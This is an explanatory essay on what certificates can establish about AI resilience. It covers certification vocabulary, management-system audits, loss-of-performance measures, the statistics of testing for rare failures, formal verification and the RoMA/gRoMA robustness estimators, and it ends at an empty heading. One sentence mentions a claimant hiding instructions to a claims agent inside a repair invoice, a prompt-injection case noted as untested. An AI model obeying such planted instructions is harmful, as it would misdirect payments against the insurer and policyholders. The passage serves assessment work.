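# What certification can and cannot establish about the resilience of AI systems

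## What does an AI certificate say, and what is resilience?

In certification, an independent assessor checks a product, service or organisation against written requirements and records the result. A certificate for an AI system is the assessor's statement that a named system met stated requirements under stated conditions. People who rely on a certificate usually want broader assurance that the system will keep working when its inputs shift, a component fails or somebody attacks it, and that it will recover if it does stop working. Engineers call this ability resilience. Whether a certificate supports any conclusion about resilience depends on exactly what the assessor stated.

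### The vocabulary of certification

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the basic terms. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object meets specified requirements, which can be any "need or expectation that is stated". The assessor chooses what to examine (often a sample), determines its properties by testing, inspection or audit, reviews whether that work was adequate, makes a decision and, if it is favourable, issues a statement of conformity. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively to find out how far the object meets the requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

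A statement of conformity is called a declaration when the product's maker issues it. It is called a certification when it comes from a third party that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A consultant whom the maker hires and controls counts as the maker. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity provides assurance but is not, by itself, a legal guarantee.

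Certifiers and laboratories can themselves be accredited, which means an authoritative body attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent in their work. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released*, the American accreditation body ANAB accredits laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers mainly against ISO/IEC 17065. International networks of accreditation bodies let a certificate from one country count in another. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a proposal for aligning AI rules across borders, treats extending those networks to AI as work still to be done.

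Requirements mostly come from standards, which are documents that a recognised body approves by consensus for common and repeated use. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) sorts standards into five types: specifications, test methods, practices, guidelines and definitions. An assessor can normally measure a product against only the first three. For robots that help people at home or in hospital, one ISO standard lists the safety requirements, a companion document gives the test methods, and a certifier applies both. Standards are voluntary until a law or a contract makes them compulsory. As a result, the workplace safety regulator in Britain covers such a robot in a care home, but nobody covers the same robot in a private house.

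A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Winfield and Studley call benchmarks informal standards, because a research community writes them without the drafting and approval procedures of a standards body. The word goes back to gunsmiths who clamped rifles to a bench so they could compare the spread of shots without the variability of a human marksman. AI benchmarks similarly tend to leave out the people who will use a system and much of its surroundings, which a certifier has to consider.

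A certificate generally rests on a standard, and the standard needs a test method. A benchmark may supply the test, and accreditation is evidence that the people who ran it are competent. A weakness in any of these weakens the certificate. If the standard requires only "appropriate" accuracy, even a careful laboratory can certify nothing more specific. Winfield and Studley argue that certification gives the public confidence that technical systems are safe, which is plausible for robots with detailed safety specifications. However, their argument is conceptual, and they do not compare accident rates between certified and uncertified machines.

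### Why buyers want certificates

A hypothetical insurer wants to buy an AI agent that settles 100,000 claims a month. The agent reads each claim, looks up the policy, decides what the insurer owes and sends the money. ISO/IEC (2022) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. However, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition, and notes that OpenAI stresses independent completion of tasks while Anthropic stresses a language model's control over its own process and tools. For a certifier, the label matters less than what the system can do, which here includes paying out money.

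Several vendors offer claims agents, and all advertise accuracy and safety. Suppose half of the agents are worth €100,000 a year to the insurer and half are worth €40,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It will pay no more than the average, €70,000. If a good agent costs €80,000 a year to build and run, its vendor leaves the market. The share of good agents falls, the price insurers will pay falls with it, and in the end only the €40,000 agents are on sale. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970 using the example of used cars, where bad cars are called "lemons" in American slang.

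Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to AI in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*. They argue that a firm that pays for safety teams and adversarial testing cannot charge more for its product because buyers discount every firm's claims equally. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially and only 14% rated their own risk-assessment capabilities as good. The survey is thin evidence for the argument. It suggests that investors find quality hard to judge, which is Akerlof's premise, but it does not show good vendors leaving the market, which is his conclusion.

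Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a good vendor that publishes its test results exposes its product's weaknesses to competitors, regulators and plaintiffs, while a vendor that keeps quiet avoids this risk. Readers also cannot verify what a vendor publishes. The insurer could run its own trial on old claims, but a trial that would reveal a rare error is expensive, and every insurer would have to repeat it, whereas an outside assessor can do the work once for all of them.

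A certificate helps the insurer only if it is much harder for the vendor of a bad agent to get than for the vendor of a good one. If both can get it with the same paperwork, the insurer is back to paying €70,000. The market argument also leaves out policyholders, who do not choose the claims agent but go unpaid when it wrongly refuses their claims. A certificate that satisfies the insurer may not protect them, which is one reason for legal duties in addition to market demand.

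### A model, a system or an organisation

A conformity assessment can cover almost anything, including a product, a process, a person or a company. In AI, the usual candidates are the model, the deployed system around it, and the organisation that runs the system.

The model inside the claims agent is a trained network that turns text and images into text. The deployed system also includes the model's instructions, the policy database, the payment software, the limits on what the agent may pay, and the staff who handle difficult cases. Even if the model reads every policy perfectly, the system can pay a claim twice because the payment software repeats a request after a timeout. Conversely, a mediocre model may be harmless in a system where a person approves every payment over €500, and that system would deserve its certificate. But the certificate would not be evidence about a product that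 uses the same model without the approval step. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that most evaluation today covers models and their outputs, while the effects on people depend on how the models are deployed.

Certificates for organisations are easier to misread. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to handle its AI. Its main clauses cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and an annex lists reference controls. An auditor checks whether the organisation has these arrangements and follows them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked case in which a company, TechMed, has a certificate that satisfies a German distributor's contractual demand for mature governance.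 The certificate is evidence that TechMed has a documented and audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular TechMed system is safe, lawful or fair.

Two other works reach the same conclusion. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), on AI that controls physical machinery, leaves the ISO/IEC 42001 audit result unchanged and adds a separate technical diagnosis, because the audit does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) makes the legal point that certification to a management standard does not amount to compliance with the EU's AI Act, which calls for an assessment of the individual system.

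An audit of the claims agent shows why. The insurer's risk procedure requires a named manager to review the agent's error rate each quarter. The manager finds 1 error in 200 claims, records that the company accepts the risk, and signs. An auditor may find nothing wrong with the procedure, even though the agent's error rate is fifty times higher than 1 in 10,000. Conversely, a small vendor with no written procedures may ship an excellent agent. The vendor's weakness shows up later, when it releases an update that nobody was responsible for checking.

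The organisational certificate still has some value. If an agent can make payments, the organisation must at least record in its risk assessment that the system takes actions. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated ten governance instruments and gave ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for assurance and for coverage of the system's life cycle, but "none" for evidence of impact and for signals that a market can use. The group made these ratings itself and uses them to argue for a new kind of certificate, but the pattern fits the standard's purpose.

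### Reliability, robustness and resilience

A claims agent that settles ordinary claims correctly all year is reliable. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines reliability as the ability of an item to do what is required of it without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Because the definition includes the conditions, a reliability figure that omits them has no clear meaning.

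The agent is also robust if it stays just as accurate when claimants send blurred photographs or write in dialect. Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The drafters took this definition from ISO/IEC's vocabulary for AI, but weakened "any" circumstances to "a variety of" circumstances. The change makes the definition usable for assessors, who cannot test every circumstance.

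Resilience matters most once performance does drop. The same vocabulary defines it as a system's capability to maintain its functions and structure in the face of internal or external change, and to degrade gracefully when it must. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapts that wording in its risk-management framework for AI, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also defines resilience more briefly as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. NIST's glossary of computer-security terms has ten separate definitions of resilience. Several allow a system to run in a degraded state so long as it preserves essential functions, and require recovery "in a time frame consistent with mission needs". *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) merges NIST's wordings into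 a single definition for AI, in which a resilient system anticipates disruption, withstands it or continues in reduced form, and then recovers its full capability in time.

Definitions of resilience differ on whether it includes prevention. Some engineers count only what a system does after trouble arrives. *System Resilience*, an entry in the systems-engineering reference work SEBoK, calls this the reactive perspective. Others include steps taken beforehand, as does the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), which describes resilience as the capability to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity. The narrower meaning is more useful for certification, because an agent that has so far avoided all trouble has produced no evidence of how it would cope with any. In this narrower sense, resilience is a system's ability to withstand disturbance, keep its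 essential functions and recover.

A 2024 draft of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), describes robustness as one means to resilience. Every resilient system is dependable, but a dependable system need not be resilient, especially if its designers did not plan for extreme stress or recovery. The draft also allows a system to perform to a lower standard under adversity than in normal conditions. Someone has to choose that lower standard, and the draft suggests using an acceptable time to recovery and a minimum acceptable capability.

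### Measuring lost performance

Earthquake engineers faced this problem before AI developers did. Fraunhofer's *System Resilience* includes a definition from MCEER, an American earthquake-engineering centre, under which a resilient system reduces the chance of a shock, absorbs a shock if one occurs and recovers quickly. Michel Bruneau and colleagues turned the idea into a number in a 2003 paper on the resilience of communities to earthquakes. Let $Q(t)$ be performance at time $t$, as a percentage of normal. A disturbance begins at $t_0$, and performance is back to 100 at $t_1$. The loss is

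$$L = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[100 - Q(t)\right] dt$$

On a graph of performance against time, $L$ is the area between the normal level and the actual curve. A smaller area means a more resilient response.

Suppose the claims agent loses its connection to the policy database. Its performance immediately drops from 100 to 60, stays there for 5 hours, then rises in a straight line back to 100 over 10 hours. During the first 5 hours, the agent loses 40 × 5 = 200 percentage-point-hours of performance. The loss during recovery is the area of a triangle, ½ × 40 × 10 = 200. The total is 400 percentage-point-hours, the same as 4 hours of complete standstill. An agent that works round the clock on 100,000 claims a month settles about 139 an hour, so the incident delays roughly 550 claims.

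The measure combines depth and duration in one figure, which is convenient for comparing designs but risky in a certificate. A total stop for 4 hours also loses 400, as does a 2-point shortfall lasting 200 hours. An insurer might tolerate the small shortfall but lose customers over the total stop, so a certificate should state the lowest acceptable level and the longest acceptable recovery time alongside the area.

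The result also depends heavily on the choice of $Q$. If performance means claims settled per hour, an agent that reacts to a missing database by approving every claim scores 100 throughout and appears perfectly resilient, so performance must mean claims settled *correctly* per hour. Because $L$ is zero for an undisturbed system, an assessor who wants to learn about recovery must wait for an incident or stage one.

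### The claims agent's certificate

A complete certified claim specifies the object and its version, the operating conditions, the requirement, the evidence, the confidence that the evidence supports, the expiry date and the conditions for withdrawal. The following example for the claims agent uses only invented details.

| Part of the claim | Claims agent |
|---|---|
| Object and version | Release 3.2: the language model and its backup, their instructions, the links to the policy database and the payment system, and the adjusters on call |
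| Operating conditions | Household-damage claims of up to €5,000, in English, through the insurer's web form; at most 100,000 claims a month |
| Requirement: errors | At most 1 wrong payment in 10,000 claims |
| Requirement: recovery | After an outage of the main model, the database or the payment link, at least 60% of normal performance at all times, 100% within 15 hours, and a loss of at most 400 percentage-point-hours |
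| Evidence | A random sample of claims that adjusters settled again by hand; one staged outage of each component |
| Confidence | 95% for the error limit |
| Expiry | 12 months after issue, or on any change to the object |
| Withdrawal | Suspension if monthly checks show errors above the limit; withdrawal if the vendor does not correct the fault within 30 days |

A "wrong payment" is any settlement that differs from what the policy entitles the claimant to, including a refusal where the insurer owes money. If the term covered only money sent in error, an agent that refused every claim would pass. At full volume the limit allows an average of ten wrong payments a month.

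The error limit also applies during an outage. The agent may slow down and pass claims to the adjusters, but it must stay within the limit. This is what graceful degradation means in claims handling, and it is why the certified object includes the adjusters. According to the 2024 ISO/IEC draft, a system's resilience depends on many other systems, including those that maintain and repair it. If the insurer lays off the adjusters, the recovery claim no longer holds, even though the software is unchanged.

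The 95% confidence figure means that if the agent's true error rate were above 1 in 10,000, a sample as good as the one the assessor saw would turn up less than one time in twenty. Testing for an error this rare takes a sample of tens of thousands of claims. The recovery requirement has no comparable figure, because one staged outage per component shows little more than that the agent recovered on that occasion. Many readers will apply the 95% to the recovery requirement too, but nothing in the certificate justifies this.

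Expiry and withdrawal limit the claim to a particular period and version. ISO/IEC define suspension as a temporary restriction of all or part of the statement, withdrawal as its revocation, and surveillance as the repeated assessment that keeps the statement valid. These provisions matter more for an AI product than for a boiler because a vendor can replace the language model overnight without changing the product's name or appearance. Under the terms above, release 3.3 has no certificate until somebody assesses it.

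The disturbances in the recovery row are all breakdowns. This assessor has not tested deliberate disturbances, such as a claimant hiding instructions to the agent in a repair invoice.

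## How much can testing prove about rare failures?

The claims agent's certificate states, with 95% confidence, that the agent makes at most 1 wrong payment in 10,000 claims. An assessor can establish that limit by testing alone. Lower permitted failure rates require more tests, and the rates required in aviation would take far more tests than anybody could run.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent settles any given claim wrongly with probability $p$, and the assessor checks $n$ claims drawn at random. Each claim comes out right with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ come out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. The assessor wants an agent that breaks the limit to survive the test no more than one time in twenty, and therefore sets

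$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Equivalent in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 claims | 300 | 2 hours of the agent's work |
| 1 in 10,000 claims | 30,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in a million claims | 3 million | 30 months |
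| 1 in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years on one machine |

Testing the claims agent on a sample of 30,000 claims is feasible but laborious. If an adjuster takes 15 minutes to settle each claim again by hand, the sample takes 7,500 hours, more than four years' work for one person. The adjusters also have to be more accurate than the agent, because adjusters who err once in 1,000 claims will raise about 30 false alarms.

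Good agents often fail this test. An agent with half the permitted error rate gets through 30,000 claims without a mistake only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails one time in four. An assessor who decides in advance to tolerate a single error needs about 47,000 claims. Bad agents sometimes pass, and a vendor can exploit this by repeating the test. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a vendor that can retry with fresh samples and report only the success has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts the vendor made.

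Even if the certificate is true, it allows an average of ten wrong payments a month, or 120 a year. At that rate, chance alone would produce sixteen or more in about one month in twenty. If the agent wrongly refuses a policyholder's claim, that error does not show that the certificate is false.

The assessor tests the recovery requirement by staging one outage per component. With $n=1$, the same formula gives $p=0.95$, so one successful recovery rules out only failure rates above 95%. To show that the agent recovers from at least nine in ten database outages, the assessor would have to stage 29 of them without a failed recovery. Showing that it recovers from at least 99 in 100 would take 299 outages without a failed recovery.

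### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that the sample comes from real use, and that the system stays the same.

Tests are not independent when their cases resemble one another. Suppose the 30,000 claims come from 300 storms, with 100 nearly identical claims from each, and the agent treats all the claims from one storm alike. The assessor has then run something closer to 300 tests than 30,000, and can rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the independence assumption with a model that has two unknowns: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that it fails when the run before it failed. If the second is higher, failures cluster. Long stretches without a failure are then more common at the same overall failure rate, so a test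 without failures is weaker evidence of reliability.

A sample can also be drawn independently and still not represent the claims the agent will handle. If the assessor draws every claim from the summer months, the sample contains hardly any burst pipes. If burst pipes make up 5% of a full year's claims and the agent gets 1 in 100 of them wrong, those claims alone produce 5 errors per 10,000 claims, five times the limit, and the test could not have shown it. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, the computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress that software's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

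Changes to the system also limit what testing can prove. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts test results only for the software version that produced them. Under this rule, a vendor that updates its language model every month needs 30,000 fresh claims every month. The paper considers data from earlier versions probably unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain what a retrained model does differently. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount, and that the way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time without trouble.

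### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the best-known numerical safety target. Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box* that an industry guideline, ARP 4754, assigns each aircraft function an acceptable failure probability based on how critical it is. For flight control, the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with one such system, would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years.

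Levy and Perl take aviation as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical thresholds for very complex systems, but the history is less encouraging for software. The version of the 10⁻⁹ requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults. DO-178, the standard for airborne software, sets no numerical error rate because its drafters concluded that the available methods did not give trustworthy estimates. It instead prescribes a documented and traceable development process. Levy and Perl report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified this way, though their source dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A good accident record is evidence that the process works, but it does not establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related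 electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, although it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. They treat software as a black box that fails on each input with a constant probability $p$, so the chance of at least one failure in $n$ inputs is $1-(1-p)^n$. They require a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the figure in the table above. Software that just meets this requirement would run for 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so seeing one failure would take over a million years on a single test unit, or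 114 years on 10,000 units at once.

Butler and Finelli also rule out the obvious shortcuts. One is to use a statistical model to extrapolate the improvement as developers find and fix bugs during testing. In one program they examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as the developers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Because rarer bugs take longer to appear, each improvement takes more testing than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

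Faster testing helps in some cases. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, and testers can seldom run it much faster than real time. A system that received one input a month and took a tenth of a second to handle it could meet the same hourly target after 16 days of tests. The claims agent is closer to the second system, since an assessor can feed it old claims as fast as the computers can process them. But testing can go only as fast as the adjusters can check the answers, and Butler and Finelli likewise note that judging an output often takes longer than producing it.

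Another shortcut is redundancy. An insurer might use two language models and pay only when they agree. If each errs on 1 claim in 100 and their errors are independent, both err together on 1 in 10,000. But some claims are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of them have illegible invoices, each model independently gets a tenth of those wrong, and neither fails on the rest. Each model still errs on 1 claim in 100, but both now err together on 1 in 1,000, ten times as often as if all their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, diversity helped, but much less than independence would predict.

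Their central result concerns what a clean record allows anybody to expect. They use Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins in near-total ignorance, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. By the same formula, an agent that has passed 30,000 tests without a mistake has only a 23% chance of handling a month's 100,000 claims without one. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours, or begin with strong reasons for confidence.

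### Evidence from outside the test

Assessors do know some things before testing begins, such as how the developers work and whether the design includes a simple backup. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in principle that this knowledge could help, but expected little from it. If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ earlier products, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure on the next product is still one in twelve.

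Some of the same researchers later made the reply rigorous. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and with few or no failures in the data an arbitrary choice of prior can settle the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for much less. In their conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the system meets an ambitious engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a floor below which no real system's failure rate can go. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion. For a clean test this prior places all the assessor's doubt just above the limit $p$, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. When failure rates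 are small, the number of clean tests needed for a final confidence $c$ works out as

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car kills no more often per mile than human drivers did in 2013, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident of that, the car needs 476 million.

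Suppose the claims agent's engineering goal is 1 error in a million. By the formula, it then needs about 52,000 clean claims at 10% prior confidence, 30,000 at 50%, and 7,500 at 90%. At 95% it needs none, because the assessor already has the confidence that the certificate requires. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior, so the justification for the prior needs as much scrutiny as the test. To justify their prior, car makers can point to a simple emergency-stop system that contains no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The claims agent could have a similar check that blocks any payment above the policy's limit. That check would not prevent wrongful refusals, though, and it is hard to think of a simple device that would.

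Recorded failures also sharply increase the amount of testing that conservative inference requires. Zhao and colleagues find that, with 43 deaths on record, supporting a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles under the classical method and 79 billion under theirs, even with 90% prior confidence.

The method also applies to a new version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The old version needed fewer because the assessor started with 90% confidence that it met a very ambitious goal, whereas confidence in the new version rests only on a comparison with the old. *Reusing Operational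 Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the approach by giving earlier evidence a partial weight, whereas common practice either keeps all of it or discards all of it. This makes frequent updates easier than the rule in *Safety Case Templates* does, but someone must still justify the weight. However, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that researchers have also used conservative inference to identify cases in which road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability.

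### Proof instead of testing

Formal verification avoids sampling. An engineer writes a property as a mathematical statement, and a program either proves that the property holds for every permitted input or finds an input that violates it.

The standard example of proving how a neural network will behave is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take in the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and recommend a turn or no action. Guy Katz and colleagues proved that these networks satisfy specific safety properties, such as always advising a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The proof covers every such encounter, whereas a test could sample a million of them and still miss a failure.

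Each ACAS Xu network has 300 artificial neurons, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network's output is a simple linear function of its input, which a solver can check easily. But there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. The solver saves time by ruling out large groups of patterns together, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the size of the network, because the problem is what computer scientists call NP-complete. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than the language model in the claims agent has. The solver also needs the network's internal weights, which commercial vendors seldom share.

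The remaining difficulty is stating the property to be proved, and a larger computer would not remove it. "Advise a strong right turn" is easy to formalise, but "Pay what the policy entitles the claimant to" is not, since people go to court over what policies mean. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof concerns a formal description of a product and its environment, and the description may be wrong. The ACAS Xu proofs, for example, do not cover a faulty sensor that reports the intruder on the wrong side.

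Formal methods are more immediately useful for the ordinary software around a model. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested AI systems on 500 software-repair tasks. In one configuration, the repairs passed the usual tests on 421 tasks (84.2%). An automated audit confirmed that 122 of those repairs violated a formal specification of what the code should do, which cut the success rate to 59.8%. For the claims agent, a vendor could specify that the payment software never pays the same claim twice, and prove it, without proving anything about the language model.

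### RoMA and gRoMA

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want regulators to use statistics where proof is infeasible. They observe that the EU's AI Act and comparable frameworks require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe but do not quantify acceptable risk or provide a way to check it. In April 2026 they proposed a two-stage certificate. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, $\varepsilon$. An assessor then uses two existing tools to check whether the system's failure probability is at most $\delta$.

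The first tool, RoMA, comes from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*. It estimates how often small random disturbances to one input, such as noise in a photograph, make a classifier give a confident wrong answer:

1. Take one input that the network classifies correctly, and make perhaps 1,000 randomly disturbed copies within the permitted range.
2. Run each copy through the network and record the highest confidence score that any *wrong* label receives.
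3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a statistical test that is sensitive to the curve's tails.
4. If they do not, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box-Cox transformation, and check again. If they still do not, stop and report failure.
5. Calculate from the fitted curve how much of it lies above the threshold for a confident error.

In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 disturbed copies of an image. The wrong-label scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold for a confident error, 0.6, is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so about 4% of disturbances cause one.

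The second tool, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023), extends this from one input to a whole category. It draws a sample of inputs from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. In a test on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, with 100 images per category, aeroplanes scored highest, at 99.91%, and cats and ships lowest, at 99.52%. Differences between categories are useful to a certifier, who might require a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs. Neither tool requires access to the network's internal workings.

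Levy and Perl illustrate their certificate with an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians. They take over the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Each disturbance $i$ has an exposure weight $\omega_i$, the share of driving time in which it occurs, and the total must stay within the budget:

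$$\sum_i \omega_i \, P(\text{failure} \mid \varepsilon_i) \le \delta$$

For instance, glare might be present 10% of the time and cause failures at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹, scratches 1% of the time at 2 × 10⁻⁸, and noise all the time at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The weighted sum of these rates is exactly 10⁻⁹. The assessor would then run gRoMA on images of pedestrians and certify the brake if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the limit. Levy and Perl call the case a proof of concept. It includes no sample size, measured scores or result, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that any brake could pass.

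gRoMA's result also can't be compared directly with the limit, because the limit is a rate per hour and gRoMA yields a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every misread picture caused a failure, the limit per picture would be about 10⁻¹⁴. But one misread picture will not usually stop a car from braking, so the real conversion depends on the rest of the braking system, which gRoMA does not cover.

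### How far the estimates reach

The best evidence for RoMA is a comparison with exact answers. On the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, a formal algorithm can divide the whole input range and calculate the true share of harmful disturbances. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In another check, on language models given text with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%.

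These results are good for failure rates of around 6%, but much less reassuring for rare failures. The larger of the two errors on text, 0.17 percentage points, is 17 times the failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allowed for the claims agent. To certify a brake at 10⁻⁹, the method would have to be accurate at a level 100,000 times smaller than the claims agent's limit.

Levy and Perl cannot directly check such accuracy, because RoMA estimates the rate of rare failures without sampling any. It fits a normal curve to the common results and extrapolates. On that curve, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies a little beyond three. Suppose 1 disturbance in 10,000 hits a narrow defect in the network and produces a confident error. A sample of 1,000 misses the defect about 90% of the time. When it does, the scores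 may look normally distributed, and the fitted curve may then put the failure rate at one in a billion. Levy and Perl concede that missing such a defect could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of 10,000 images produced normally distributed scores before rescaling. With rescaling, RoMA returned an answer for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. The images it could not score may well be the difficult ones. On text with typing errors, the scores frequently fail the normality test even after rescaling, which matters for a claims agent that reads what people type. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the disturbances until the scores pass, for example by replacing whole words with words of similar meaning. The resulting certificate would be valid for the redefined disturbance but would not cover the typing errors that claimants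 make.

The averaging step is just as demanding. When each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of inputs needed for a margin $m$ at 95% confidence as

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m^2}$$

A margin of 0.01 needs about 18,400 inputs, and a margin of 0.0001 about 184 million. The zero-failure bound reaches 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 inputs, because the number it needs grows with $1/p$ rather than $1/p^2$. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative, and suggest using the inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a 10⁻⁹ limit needs at 99% confidence. That calculation gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer that checked a million images a second would take about 84,000 years to test that many, so this method has the same practical limit that Butler and Finelli described.

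Levy and colleagues were able to use just 100 images per category because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, at least ten times the failure rates they were measuring. They also assumed that the scores were normally distributed, and used a range of five standard deviations either side of the mean, estimated from the data, instead of the full range from 0 to 1. With the full range, even a 5-point margin takes about 740 images.

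Robustness scores leave out some failures. RoMA models disturbances as random and accidental, so it excludes attackers, who search for the one disturbance that works. gRoMA also skips every image that the network misclassifies before any disturbance is added, although for an automatic brake, missing a pedestrian in perfect conditions is at least as serious as missing one in glare. The network in the 2023 experiment misclassified 6.3% of its test images, yet its lowest robustness score was 99.52%.

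The first stage of Levy and Perl's proposal is more durable than the rest because it does not depend on RoMA. In that stage, the authority would publish an acceptable failure rate before anybody tests the system, so that a repeat test can confirm or refute the certificate. An assessor could test the claims agent against a published limit of 1 in 10,000 using only a random sample and the zero-failure bound.

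### An audit built on random samples

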